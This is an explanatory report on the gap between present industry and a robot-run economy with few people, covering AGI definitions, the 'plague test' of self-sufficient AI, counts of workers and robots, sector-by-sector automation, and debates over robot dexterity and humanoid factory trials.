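# How far present industry is from a robot-run economy with few people, and whether sudden AGI would close the gap faster

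## What it would mean for an economy to run with few people

In a robot-run economy, machines would do nearly all of the production, maintenance and transport. No such economy exists today. The world produced about $118 trillion worth of goods and services in 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). That took the work of billions of people, who did jobs such as driving trucks, wiring buildings and clearing jams in packing machines.

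Rapid progress in artificial intelligence has led people to put dates and probabilities on a robot-run economy. Some expect it soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the mental work people do. Others think the physical side will take decades, however quickly AI masters mental work. Judging between these views requires knowing how much building is needed, how fast it could happen, and whether the sudden arrival of AGI would speed it up or only start it earlier. The answers depend on what "few people" means, and the phrase covers at least three different situations.

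### Three targets

In the version closest to ordinary economics, today's population of about eight billion stays and keeps consuming, but only a few people work. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models a world of this kind, in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. The model separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. The number of workers need not shrink with it. People in the model can keep their jobs, at a wage equal to the cost of the computing that would replace them, but their work no longer matters much to growth.

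A second target is an economy in which machines supply everything for a small population, say 100 million people living as Americans do now. They would need far less output than the world does today, but they would still need farms, hospitals and houses.

The last target is an economy with no people. It needs no food or housing, only chips, power stations, mines and robots, which the machines must keep running by themselves.

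The targets differ both in how much the machines must produce and in how completely they must do without human help. If machines did 99 percent of the world's present work, the remaining one percent would still occupy tens of millions of people. That would nearly meet the target of an economy with few workers, but an economy with none would fail because nobody would do the remaining work.

### What AGI does and does not include

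OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) criticises this wording for not specifying which tasks count or what "most" means. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that economic value is not a property of a mind, so a definition by market effect confuses what a system can do with what is profitable to deploy. This is a serious fault here because if AGI must outperform people at most paid work, including roofing and plumbing, then robots that can do this work must already exist when AGI arrives, and we can't ask how long after AGI they would take to build.

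Other definitions of AGI leave out physical abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) covers the cognitive abilities of a well-educated person, deliberately omits motor skills and touch, and disclaims any direct prediction about automation. Ethan Mollick's definition, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, is narrower. It covers most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer, which Mollick notes excludes the physical world and most actual jobs. Mollick judged Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, to be "almost" AGI by that standard. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had gone further in September, suggesting that people might look back on GPT-6 Astra as the model with which AGI began. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported doubts from outside evaluators, who attributed part of the model's near-perfect score on a test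 of learning in unfamiliar puzzles to custom software around it. This dispute has almost no bearing on mines or power stations.

The narrow definition of AGI is clearer for a question about industry. In this sense, AGI is AI that can do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. The term alone does not imply robots, factories or power plants.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the same separation into algebra. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines find hard many things that people find easy, such as picking up a cup. The paper takes over Restrepo's rule for how much of a task gets done:

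*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

Here *L* is the human labour on the task, *Q* is the computing power on it, and *α* is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. If *α* is infinite, the second term disappears and only people can do the task. The paper gives cognitive tasks a modest *α*, physical tasks a much higher one, and at least some physical bottlenecks an infinite one. The infinite value is an assumption, so the paper is no evidence that any physical job will stay impossible to automate. The equation also has no separate term for the robot. *Q* counts only computing, but somebody has to build the motors, the arms and the factory that makes them before computing can do physical work.

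### Self-sufficient AI and the plague test

Cotra tries to avoid the term AGI because she thinks it is too easy to water down. Her alternative is self-sufficient AI, meaning a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply and robots behind them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she debates a version of this scenario with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots. They discuss whether the machines would keep running and multiply if a plague killed all humans.

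To keep running, the AI systems would have to operate robots that maintain the power grid and data centers and replace whatever wears out. Making more copies of themselves might be easy at first, since they could make their software more efficient and run more copies on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, more copies would require more hardware, so robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centers and power stations.

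Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, said she found it hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy, because someone also has to mine the ores, run the logistics and make thousands of components. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would do the many odd jobs that nobody has a reason to automate one at a time. Even if that is right, an economy without people would still need much of today's industry.

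An AI could be capable enough to run every part of its supply chain and still fail the test. In Cotra's example, such an AI exists but people still build and maintain the power plants. If those people died, the AI would have to produce and deploy repair robots while the grid it ran on was already decaying. Cotra allows that it might find some ingenious way to survive, but it might not. Coinlive reported that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, once defined AGI by a similar thought experiment. He asked whether an AI could carry on civilisation alone if all humans disappeared and it was put into a robot body. His version assumes the AI is given a robot body, whereas Cotra counts only the robots that already exist when the people die.

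She considers it an advantage that her definition depends on deployment. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate themselves as soon as they can, which is part of why she thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee doubts that the race would be quick, which is a real disagreement with her.

Nobody can run this test in practice. Cotra expects a period in which robots are everywhere, people still do occasional tasks, and it is unclear how replaceable those people are. She therefore also suggests weaker versions, based on how many people a given population of AIs needs (her guess for today is tens of millions) and whether they must be experts or could be anyone with a camera and an earpiece taking directions from an AI.

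### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes three thresholds that a sector of the economy could cross on the way to running with few people. Each threshold depends on what happens to output when people leave the sector.

If no human could do any farm work tomorrow, seed drills and combine harvesters would stand idle and farm output would fall by 100 percent, just as it would have in the year 1000, before farms had either machine. A thousand years of mechanisation have not reduced the share of output that would be lost without human labour. Adequacy is the point at which that loss first drops below 100 percent, because the machines can produce something unaided, however slowly and badly.

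Parity comes when removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the people. The two losses can add up to more than 100 percent, because people and machines make each other more productive. Cotra estimates that farm yields would fall by well over 90 percent without machinery, and they would fall by 100 percent without people. Suppose a sector makes 100 units a year, but would make only 60 without its people and only 10 without its AI systems. It would lose 40 units in the first case and 90 in the second, so it is past parity, even though its people still add substantially to output. Parity cannot come before adequacy, because until then removing the people would cut output by 100 percent, and no loss can be larger.

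At supremacy, removing the people would raise output. Chess has already reached this stage, since a computer alone wins more games per dollar than a human and a computer together.

An economy with few workers could settle somewhere between parity and supremacy and keep its remaining workers in the jobs where they still help. An economy without people needs only adequacy, but in every sector the machines depend on at the same time. A driverless farm that gets its fuel and spare parts from human suppliers might count as adequate by Cotra's definition, but it would not run for long after a plague killed those suppliers.

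Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, the whole chain of chips, chip factories and power plants. She expects research to cross them first. She writes that reaching adequacy in production would then mainly require rolling out AI widely and manufacturing enough actuators, the parts that move a robot. The main dispute is over how large a task that would be.

### Stocks, flows and doubling times

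An industry can also be adequate, with output above zero, and still produce too little to sustain itself. For example, if 1,000 machines wear out at 10 percent a year and, working alone, can build replacements at only 5 percent a year, the industry is adequate, but about half the machines will be gone in 14 years. To pass the plague test, machines have to build replacements faster than they wear out.

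The 1,000 machines are a stock, a quantity that exists at a given moment, while the number of machines produced each year is a flow. World GDP is also a flow, and the capital stock is all existing buildings, machines and infrastructure. Forecasts about robots often confuse the two, but how many robots a given rate of production can keep in use depends on how long each one lasts. A plant that makes 10,000 robots a year, each lasting ten years, will eventually have 100,000 in use. Lee worries about robots that run for a week before a motor in the elbow fails. If nobody could repair them, the same plant would maintain a stock of fewer than 200 working robots.

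Growth rates and doubling times are two ways of expressing the same speed. A quantity that grows continuously at a rate *g* per year multiplies by *e*^(*gT*) over *T* years. It has doubled when *gT* equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, so the doubling time is

*T* = 0.69/*g*

The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At that pace, world output would double in about 22 years (0.69 / 0.031). A stock of machines that doubled every year would grow at a continuous rate of 69 percent.

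### How much 100 million people would need

Americans spent an average of $61,285 each on consumption in 2025, according to official figures in FRED's *Personal consumption expenditures per capita* (2026). At that rate, 100 million people would spend about $6.1 trillion a year, or 5 percent of the world's $118 trillion output. Economists often prefer to compare countries at purchasing power parity, which values the same goods at the same prices everywhere. By that measure, world output is about $210 trillion and the share falls to 3 percent.

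Household spending leaves out most public services and all the investment that replaces worn-out plant, but total output includes both. By IMF figures, the United States has 14.6 percent of world output at purchasing power parity and 4.3 percent of world population, so its output per person is 3.4 times the world average. At that rate, 100 million people, about 1.2 percent of humanity, would account for about 4 percent of world output. The world economy grows by more than half that amount in a normal year.

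So present industry could already supply the volume of goods the smaller target requires many times over. It lacks plant that runs without people and that machines can repair, and the size of the target determines how much of that plant somebody would have to build. If automated capacity grows from the same small base in either case, and output is a fair measure of capacity, then it reaches enough for 100 million consumers a little over four doublings before it reaches enough for the whole present economy. Those doublings would take about four years if automated plant doubled every year, and more than ninety at the growth rate of today's world economy.

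However, an economy with a twentieth of the output would need more than a twentieth of the kinds of factory. A hundred million people would still want antibiotics, ball bearings and copper wire, and each has its own chain of suppliers. Similarly, Lee argues that if the economy needs something from a mine in Chile, and machines can do 99 percent of the work there, somebody still has to be at the mine to do the rest. Cotra and Lee agree that the number of people the machines still need is worth tracking. Cotra would like a map of the whole AI production chain, showing which steps are now done by people and which by robots. One of her first questions is how automated the factories of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC already are.

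## How much of today's industry already runs without people

Comparing labour agencies' counts of workers with the robotics industry's counts of robots shows how much work machines would have to take over and how few robots there are relative to that work. Neither count measures how much production would continue without workers.

### The people who do the work now

About 3.6 billion people will have work in 2026, based on a forecast from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. The ILO expects 186 million people, or 4.9 percent of the world's labour force, to be out of work that year (UN News, 2026), which implies a labour force of 3.8 billion (186 million / 0.049). Farm statistics give a similar total. *Employment indicators 2000–2023 (July 2025 update)* (2025), from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), reports that 916 million people worked in agriculture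 in 2023. They were 26.1 percent of all workers, so about 3.5 billion people had work that year.

The ILO sorts workers by skill and does not separate physical from mental work. In 2023, according to its *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025), 40.2 percent of workers had elementary occupations, such as cleaning and labouring, or skilled jobs in farming, forestry and fishing. Nearly all of that work is physical. Another 39.7 percent were clerks, service and sales workers, craft workers and machine operators, a group that mixes physical and desk work. The remaining 20.1 percent were managers, professionals and technicians, a group that includes nurses, who spend much of the day on their feet. On these figures, between 1.5 and 2.9 billion people mainly do physical work.

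The ILO's data on generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, allow a narrower estimate. Researchers scored each occupation by how far such AI could replace people in its tasks. Jobs with little or no exposure employed 99.2 percent of workers in the elementary and farming group and 61.9 percent in the mixed group. Weighting these shares by the size of each group gives about 64 percent of the world's workers, or 2.3 billion people, in jobs below the professional level where software alone could do little of the work.

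That is a rough stand-in for physical work. It includes shop assistants and carers, who are useful partly because they are present, and it leaves out surgeons. The scores date from 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. But better software mostly raises the exposure of office work, and by itself does little to automate physical jobs such as fruit picking.

Much of today's manual work could be replaced without robots. Elementary and farming jobs make up 65.5 percent of employment in low-income countries and about 12 percent in high-income ones. Much of the difference comes from old technology such as tractors, harvesters and washing machines. If the share were as low worldwide as it is in high-income countries, about a billion fewer people would hold such jobs.

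The real saving would be smaller. High-income countries import food and clothing that people elsewhere produce, and many people who leave farming take other physical jobs, such as driving trucks or operating machines. Low wages also make machines a poor investment. The UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth* puts 57.9 percent of the world's workers in informal employment in 2025, without contracts, protections or reliable income. Few of them are likely to work near robots.

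### The robots in use

The usual definition of an industrial robot is an automatically controlled manipulator that people can reprogram for different purposes. The International Federation of Robotics' *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways* (2026) takes this definition from the standards body ISO. In practice, an industrial robot is usually an arm fixed to a factory floor.

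Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 during the year, 59 percent of them in China. Since the stock grew by 9 percent, or about 410,000 robots, roughly 190,000 of the new ones, nearly a third, must have made up for robots that went out of service.

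Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimated the output of a wider range of machines:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | research and marketing |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | inspection, security and surveillance |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | mainly electronics and car manufacturing |
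| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | mostly vacuum cleaning |
| Drones | about 16 million | various, with a recent surge in military use |

That makes nearly 50 million robots in a year, but 99 percent of them are wheeled robots or drones. The arms, quadrupeds and humanoids together come to about 670,000.

Businesses also buy robots for work away from the production line. Manufacturers sold almost 250,000 of these professional service robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Nearly half, 117,500, move or deliver goods. The next largest group is hospitality robots, most of which guide visitors, give information or let someone attend remotely by video. Floor cleaners are third. The federation collected these figures from 238 suppliers and did not scale them up to the whole industry, so actual sales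 were probably higher.

The federation counts about 7,000 humanoids, less than half of Epoch's figure. It includes only full-size models, taller than 140 centimetres, and Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) reports that the count also excludes consumer and military models. However, the federation's definition does not require a humanoid to have legs.

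The disagreement matters little to an estimate of how automated industry is, because humanoids do so little of the work. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the 2025 buyers were research institutions, or companies that wanted the robots to generate data for training AI. Carmakers, among the earliest industrial customers, were testing them in single digits or tens per plant. Many humanoids still need a person to operate them remotely, so using them doesn't eliminate the job.

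### One robot for every 720 workers

The world has 3.6 billion workers and 5 million industrial robots, or one robot for about every 720 workers. This average gives a useful first impression of the gap, but the ratio varies enormously between places.

In 2024, manufacturers in Western Europe had 267 robots for every 10,000 employees, compared with 204 in North America and 131 in Asia, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Individual countries differ far more. South Korea has 1,220 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, Germany 449, Japan 446 and China 166, according to federation figures reprinted by the electronics trade outlet I-Connect007. China buys more than half of the world's new industrial robots, but its ratio stays low because it has so many factory workers.

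South Korea shows how far a whole country's factories have gone in adopting robots. They have about one robot for every eight employees. If every workplace on Earth, including farms and hospitals, had robots at that density, the world would need about 440 million of them, 88 times the present stock. Even then the economy would not be robot-run, because there would still be about eight workers for every robot.

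The ratio also leaves out most automation. A combine harvester, a bottling line and an oil refinery replace much human labour, but none of them is a reprogrammable arm. A chemical plant may have hardly any robots and hardly any people. A low robot count is therefore weak evidence that people do the work by hand, and industry with one robot per 720 workers is far more than 0.1 percent automated.

One robot may replace more or less than one worker. An arm that welds car bodies on three shifts a day may do the work of several people, while one that stacks a few boxes an hour may do only part of one person's job.

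The most serious omission from these statistics, for judging whether industry could run with few people, is how much a plant depends on the workers it still has. A plant with a thousand robots and one electrician is almost fully automated by any of these measures. But if only the electrician can repair the power supply, the plant will stop at the first serious power fault after the electrician leaves. In Cotra's terms, the plant might be adequate, but it could not sustain itself.

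### From the mine to the building site

To renew itself, an economy has to dig up ore, turn it into metal, cut the metal into parts, make chips, generate power, put up buildings, move goods and repair what breaks. Automation has gone much further in some of these industries than in others.

Mining has some of the largest driverless fleets. In the Pilbara, an iron-ore region of Western Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto began using driverless haul trucks in 2008 and later added driverless ore trains. Staff supervise them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. The trucks follow mapped roads that the company closes to ordinary traffic, which makes driving far easier than on a public highway. People still operate excavators that fill the trucks, and mechanics service the fleet.

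Computers control much of the routine running of a steelworks, but crews have to replace the brick lining of a furnace as it wears away. Computer-controlled machine tools can cut parts through the night with nobody in the room. Before they make a different part, though, somebody usually has to change the fixtures and check the first pieces. A factory that makes one component in huge numbers can therefore run unattended for much longer than a workshop that makes fifty different ones in a week.

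Robotic arms already help to build other robots, as Denain and Rivière note, and the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has used its own machines this way for decades. Newer kinds of robot depend more on people to build them. The American company Agility built a factory called RoboFab for its humanoids, with plans for 500 staff and an eventual 10,000 robots a year, or 20 per employee. Denain and Rivière suspect this target is somewhat overstated and use 60 percent of it, or 12 per employee. They estimate that the factory actually makes between 150 and 500 robots a year.

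Drones are a more extreme case. After the war in Ukraine created a sudden demand for small attack drones, production began in artisan workshops, without any conventional factory, and grew to more than 2 million a year. This was fast because the makers could start with people at workbenches instead of waiting for an automated line. An industry can evidently make millions of robots a year with a lot of hand labour.

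Chip fabrication is probably the most automated manufacturing on the list. In a modern plant, vehicles on overhead rails carry silicon wafers between machines, and people seldom handle them. In his debate with Cotra, Lee guessed that machines already do most of the routine tasks in these plants, and that the staff are there largely because equipment can need fixing at any hour by someone with very specific knowledge. He said he did not know the semiconductor industry well enough to have a strong view.

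Collier, the moderator, gave him some indirect support. She observed that whenever people discuss moving chip production to the United States, a shortage of workers with the right training comes up. That shortage would hardly matter if the plants ran themselves. So a chip plant can need very little labour per chip and still be unable to operate without a few thousand specially trained people.

Staffing at power stations depends on the type of plant. Many hydroelectric stations, wind farms and solar farms have no permanent staff on site. Operators monitor them from a control room elsewhere and send out a crew when something fails. Nuclear stations keep licensed operators at the controls day and night, partly because regulators require it. That requirement applies whether or not a machine could do the job, so nuclear staffing levels are weak evidence of how much of the work could be automated.

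Construction is less automated than any of these. Denain and Rivière use a figure of 2,000 people for building one of Tesla's "gigafactories". By their comparison, a battery plant needs about as many people to operate it as to build it, and a car plant needs two to three times as many. At that ratio, a car plant that took 2,000 people to build would employ 4,000 to 6,000, even though carmaking is one of the two industries that buy most of the world's robotic arms.

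### Moving goods and mending machines

Some ports have automated part of their work. Rotterdam opened a container terminal with driverless vehicles and automatic stacking cranes in 1993, and several Chinese ports have since built similar ones. The machines carry and stack standard steel boxes inside a fenced yard. Dockworkers still go aboard to fasten and release the rods that secure containers on deck. Nearly all ships sail with crews, who steer them and maintain the engines.

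On streets and pavements, the vehicles have to deal with other traffic and pedestrians. Lee's example is Starship, whose delivery robots are essentially boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour. He saw them delivering lunch at George Mason University in Virginia and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. Lee could not say exactly why. He doubted the hardware had needed a breakthrough and suspected a combination of the engineering needed to make the robots reliable, the human labour needed to maintain them, and thin profits.

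This is one company, and Lee said he was guessing at the cause. The case is still useful because the robot could do the driving from the start. If he is right, the unautomated work around the robot held it back. Waymo's driverless taxis are a partial counterexample because Lee says the software was the hard part for years. Now that the software works, he expects Waymo to need years more to build the cars and win regulators' approval.

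Loading has a similar effect on freight. A self-driving truck does not unload itself, so the warehouse receiving it still needs a person at the dock or another machine that can handle whatever is inside.

All of these industries need repairs, but examples of automated repair are much harder to find. Machines have made progress with the first step, finding the fault. Inspection is one of the main uses of quadruped robots, which can walk around a site and look at the equipment. Fixing the fault generally takes a person with tools, who may have to remove several other parts to reach the broken one.

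### Why the remaining people are still there

In these industries, machines have mostly taken over routine operation, while people load, set up, repair and build. Cotra and Lee make forecasts that differ by decades, but they describe present industry similarly. Cotra described almost fully automated factories where someone still picks things up and puts them down. Lee described a simple robot that does 90 percent of a task while a person brings it the box of parts.

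The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it may sound. People write about these sites because they are unusually advanced, so a driverless mine in Australia shows little about what an average mine is like. Cotra and Lee gave informed impressions and had no survey to draw on.

Carrying things is the most common job of professional service robots, even though it is supposedly one of the jobs that stay with people. Many robotic arms only load and unload other machines. These robots all work in surroundings that somebody has arranged for them, with clear floors, standard containers and parts that always arrive in the same position. Whether a robot or a person does a task may therefore depend less on the type of task than on how much it varies each time. That would also explain why construction and repair have changed so little, since no two sites or breakdowns are quite alike.

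Lee also says the person with the box of parts is there because a fixed robot plus a human helper is cheaper, easier to repair and more durable than a humanoid that could walk over and fetch the box. A company can choose the cheapest arrangement at present wages even if a machine could carry the box. Some factory workers remain because there has not yet been a good enough reason to replace them, so the current number of workers overstates the number that industry strictly needs.

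Nobody knows how much of today's industry already runs without people. The map of AI production that Cotra asked for in 2026 would be a start. She guessed that this production involves tens of millions of people, which would be around 1 percent of the world's workforce. Existing statistics don't provide that figure, because they don't distinguish an electrician who wires a chip factory from one who wires a hotel. They also don't record how long either building would keep working without an electrician.

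## Whether today's robots could do the work if an AGI controlled them

An almost fully automated plant may still need an electrician because nobody has built a robot with a suitable body, or because no software can control such a robot well enough. If only the software is missing, AGI could operate robots that manufacturers already know how to make. If suitable bodies are missing too, engineers would still have to develop them after AGI arrived.

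Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, thinks the missing part is control. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) argues that AGI would in effect bring robots with it, because an AI that can do every remote job, including mechanical engineering and animation, must have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction. Operating a robot requires the same skills. Binder thinks the machines themselves have been good enough for decades. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. Factory arms have long been stronger and more precise than human arms, but they lacked vision and intelligence, so engineers had to program every movement in advance.

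### From remote work to robot control

Remote jobs give less practice in fast control than this suggests. An animator can spend an afternoon on two seconds of movement and redo it if it looks wrong, but a robot has only a fraction of a second to react when a glass starts to slip from its grip. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*, Binder's fuller version of the argument, accepts that large AI models are too slow to make such corrections. It proposes that a large model choose the action while a faster system controls the joints, an arrangement some robot makers already use. Binder also compares an AGI to a person at unfamiliar controls, who becomes passable within hours and proficient within months.

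That comparison assumes an AI that learns new skills as readily as people do. Present AI's abilities are much more uneven. It has begun to prove conjectures that were open for decades, while the best robot models still fail at many household chores. If a company declared that it had AGI based only on how well its system did desk work, the system might be no better at chores than today's robot models.

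Much industrial work needs no robot. Binder took the occupations that an economy would need if it only built more of itself, and split them into tasks using O*NET, a US database of what each job involves. Weighted by the number of workers, more than half of the tasks would disappear or suit a remote worker. Another 6 percent involve operating machines such as cars and cranes, where sensors and software can replace the driver, and 8 percent involve looking at things and measuring them. The remaining 33 percent require movement and manual dexterity. Half of this manual work is in factories and about a third is outdoors. The other 18 percent of the manual work, or about 6 percent of all the labour, is maintenance and repair.

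These shares are for American industry, which has already mechanised much of the work that people elsewhere do by hand. They also leave out hospitals, restaurants and most other services. An economy that served eight billion people would probably need hands for a larger share of its work.

### What remote control shows about the bodies

When a person operates a robot remotely, a human brain is in control, so the robot's performance is a test of its body. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* describes a Wall Street Journal trial in which an operator in a virtual-reality headset used the humanoid NEO to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry. Humanoids do such chores slowly and clumsily. Binder treats this as the minimum the body can do, because remote control is itself clumsy and the same body might do better with a better controller.

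The demonstrations include no digging and no power tools. Binder says this is because the makers are aiming at the home market, where safety matters more than strength. Some industrial arms can lift 2,300 kilograms, but Binder concedes that no machine yet matches the human arm's combination of strength, precision and give, and a repair robot may need all three for the same job.

Binder's other evidence comes from people who have lost an arm. Many farm, weld or work in construction with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers that open and close by a cable. This is good evidence that an intelligent operator can do a lot with a crude gripper, but it is weaker evidence about robots, because the wearer feels the cable's pull through a shoulder harness and usually has one natural hand to help.

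### Brooks and the sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, thinks today's robots have inadequate bodies and training methods. His September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* starts with the human hand, which has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With numbed fingertips, she repeatedly failed to pick up a match, then fumbled to turn it the right way round, and took four times as long.

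Brooks's main concern is training data. AI learned to handle speech, images and text from huge collections of recordings, which engineers knew how to prepare because they had long experience transmitting sound, pictures and writing. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Robot companies train on videos of people's hands or recordings of people operating robots remotely, which contain little or no information about touch. Brooks also doubts that the robots are learning the right thing. Most training methods link what the sensors detect at each moment directly to an action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

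Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* forecasts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, even if it improves markedly.

The match experiment also partly supports Binder, because the woman did light the match. Losing the feeling in her fingertips only made her slower, and an employer can weigh slowness against wages. However, she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the force in her muscles, so a robot that lacked both senses would be worse off than she was.

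Some of Brooks's evidence is already out of date. He cited fifteen challenges for robots from the roboticist Benjie Holson, all of which an eight-year-old could do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*, the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them within a few months of Holson's post, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Holson has since set harder challenges, which no robot has yet completed. Brooks also criticised the humanoid maker Figure AI for training its robots without touch. The company's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a newer controller that uses touch sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the palms.

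Factories can also get by with robots whose sense of touch is far narrower than a human hand's, because a production line consists of single tasks. At a factory in Shanghai, robots fit memory cards into servers. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* describes a demonstration of the system in which arms used vision and force sensing to adjust each card as it went in.

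Brooks and Binder disagree less about future robots than their conclusions suggest. Brooks argues against the idea that a humanoid could take over any manual job without changes to the job. He expects successful robots to have wheels and grippers and to come in many specialised forms. Binder wants to change the jobs to suit robots. An engineer can bolt a drill to a robot arm, so the arm doesn't need fingers to hold it. Guide pins can bring parts into line, and when a machine fails, a robot can pull out the whole faulty module and leave the delicate repair for a workbench. Lee accepts a version of this, and thinks cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned the world's machines with "bigger knobs".

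Redesign works best in new plants. Existing ones have many connectors behind flanges and screws inside cabinets, which a mechanic finds by feel, and Binder expects this work to take longest to automate. So even if an AGI could operate every existing robot, it could not take over today's factories until someone rebuilt parts of them.

### Better software in the same bodies

Cotra thinks poor software limits humanoids more than poor bodies do. In September 2026, Figure published a result that helps test this, because it compared two models on the same body. Its humanoids tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that they finished the whole task in 56 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. Better training therefore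 eliminated about half of the failures (47 of 91 percentage points) without a better body, which strongly supports Cotra's view for chores of this kind.

The Figure trials are much weaker evidence against Brooks, because they mostly avoided the tasks for which he thinks touch is essential. He himself quotes Holson's observation that a robot can fold towels by opening and closing its hand, with a precision of one to three centimetres and no sense of touch.

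Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 model often fails at tasks that need dexterous hands. The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026) says the model can control a five-fingered hand with 22 independent movements. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a humanoid with this hand succeeded in 92 percent of attempts at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36 percent at screwing one in. It succeeded in 44 percent of attempts at tying a rubbish bag, 40 percent at a task with a ziplock bag and 32 percent at one with a dustpan. A pair of arms with simple grippers succeeded in 74 percent of attempts at the easier job of picking things up and putting them down.

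A robot hand that can unscrew a bulb can grip and turn it. Screwing one in also requires lining up the thread, which people do partly by feel, so the low score could be due to poor control, a missing sense of touch, or both. Cotra suggests asking whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which demand from AGI operators might overcome; if not, building one still requires a discovery.

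### Starship, Waymo and the need for repairs

Lee also argues that few companies would want a prototype robot even if it could do every human task. It might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades.

Starship's delivery robots are his main precedent. If he is right that repairs and thin profits slowed their spread, better software would have helped only indirectly. An AGI might have designed a sturdier robot, but someone would still have had to collect the ones that broke down.

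Waymo fits Cotra's view better, because the car was ready long before the software. Lee recalls that ten years ago the software handled 99 percent of cases correctly, but that it was very hard to predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix. Waymo also still has to map each new city and adapt its software, which Binder thinks would be unnecessary for a system with human-level intelligence.

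But the taxis rely on people for more than driving decisions. When San Francisco had a large power cut on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 unlit traffic signals, but many of the cars sent requests for remote staff to confirm what to do. The staff could not keep up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks, who recounts the episode, adds that Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Other people clean the cars and plug them in. An AGI could presumably have handled the traffic signals without remote staff, but it could not have closed the door because the car has no arm.

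### Humanoids at work

In most published factory trials, humanoids are slower than people. At a Chinese factory that makes wheel bearings, Kuavo humanoids take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. After about 15,000 practice grasps, the robots succeed more than 98 percent of the time. In a year, about a dozen of them handled over 60,000 parts in around 1,000 hours. That is probably the total for the whole group, or less than 100 hours per robot, because one robot working at the stated speed would need a little over 600 hours to load that many parts. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that the Chinese robot maker UBTech puts the productivity of its Walker S2 at 30 to 50 percent of a human worker's and is aiming for 80 percent by 2027. A person has to change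 the robot's hands when it switches tasks.

BMW tried a Figure 02 humanoid for eleven months at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot loaded 90,000 metal parts in just over 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. It worked for about 16 percent of the available time and did only one operation, in an area that BMW had prepared for it. BMW's head of logistics later told the New York Times that the humanoids on trial there were "still slower than humans", as quoted in AutoSpies' *Walking And Talking Robots Are Coming To The Factory Floor*.

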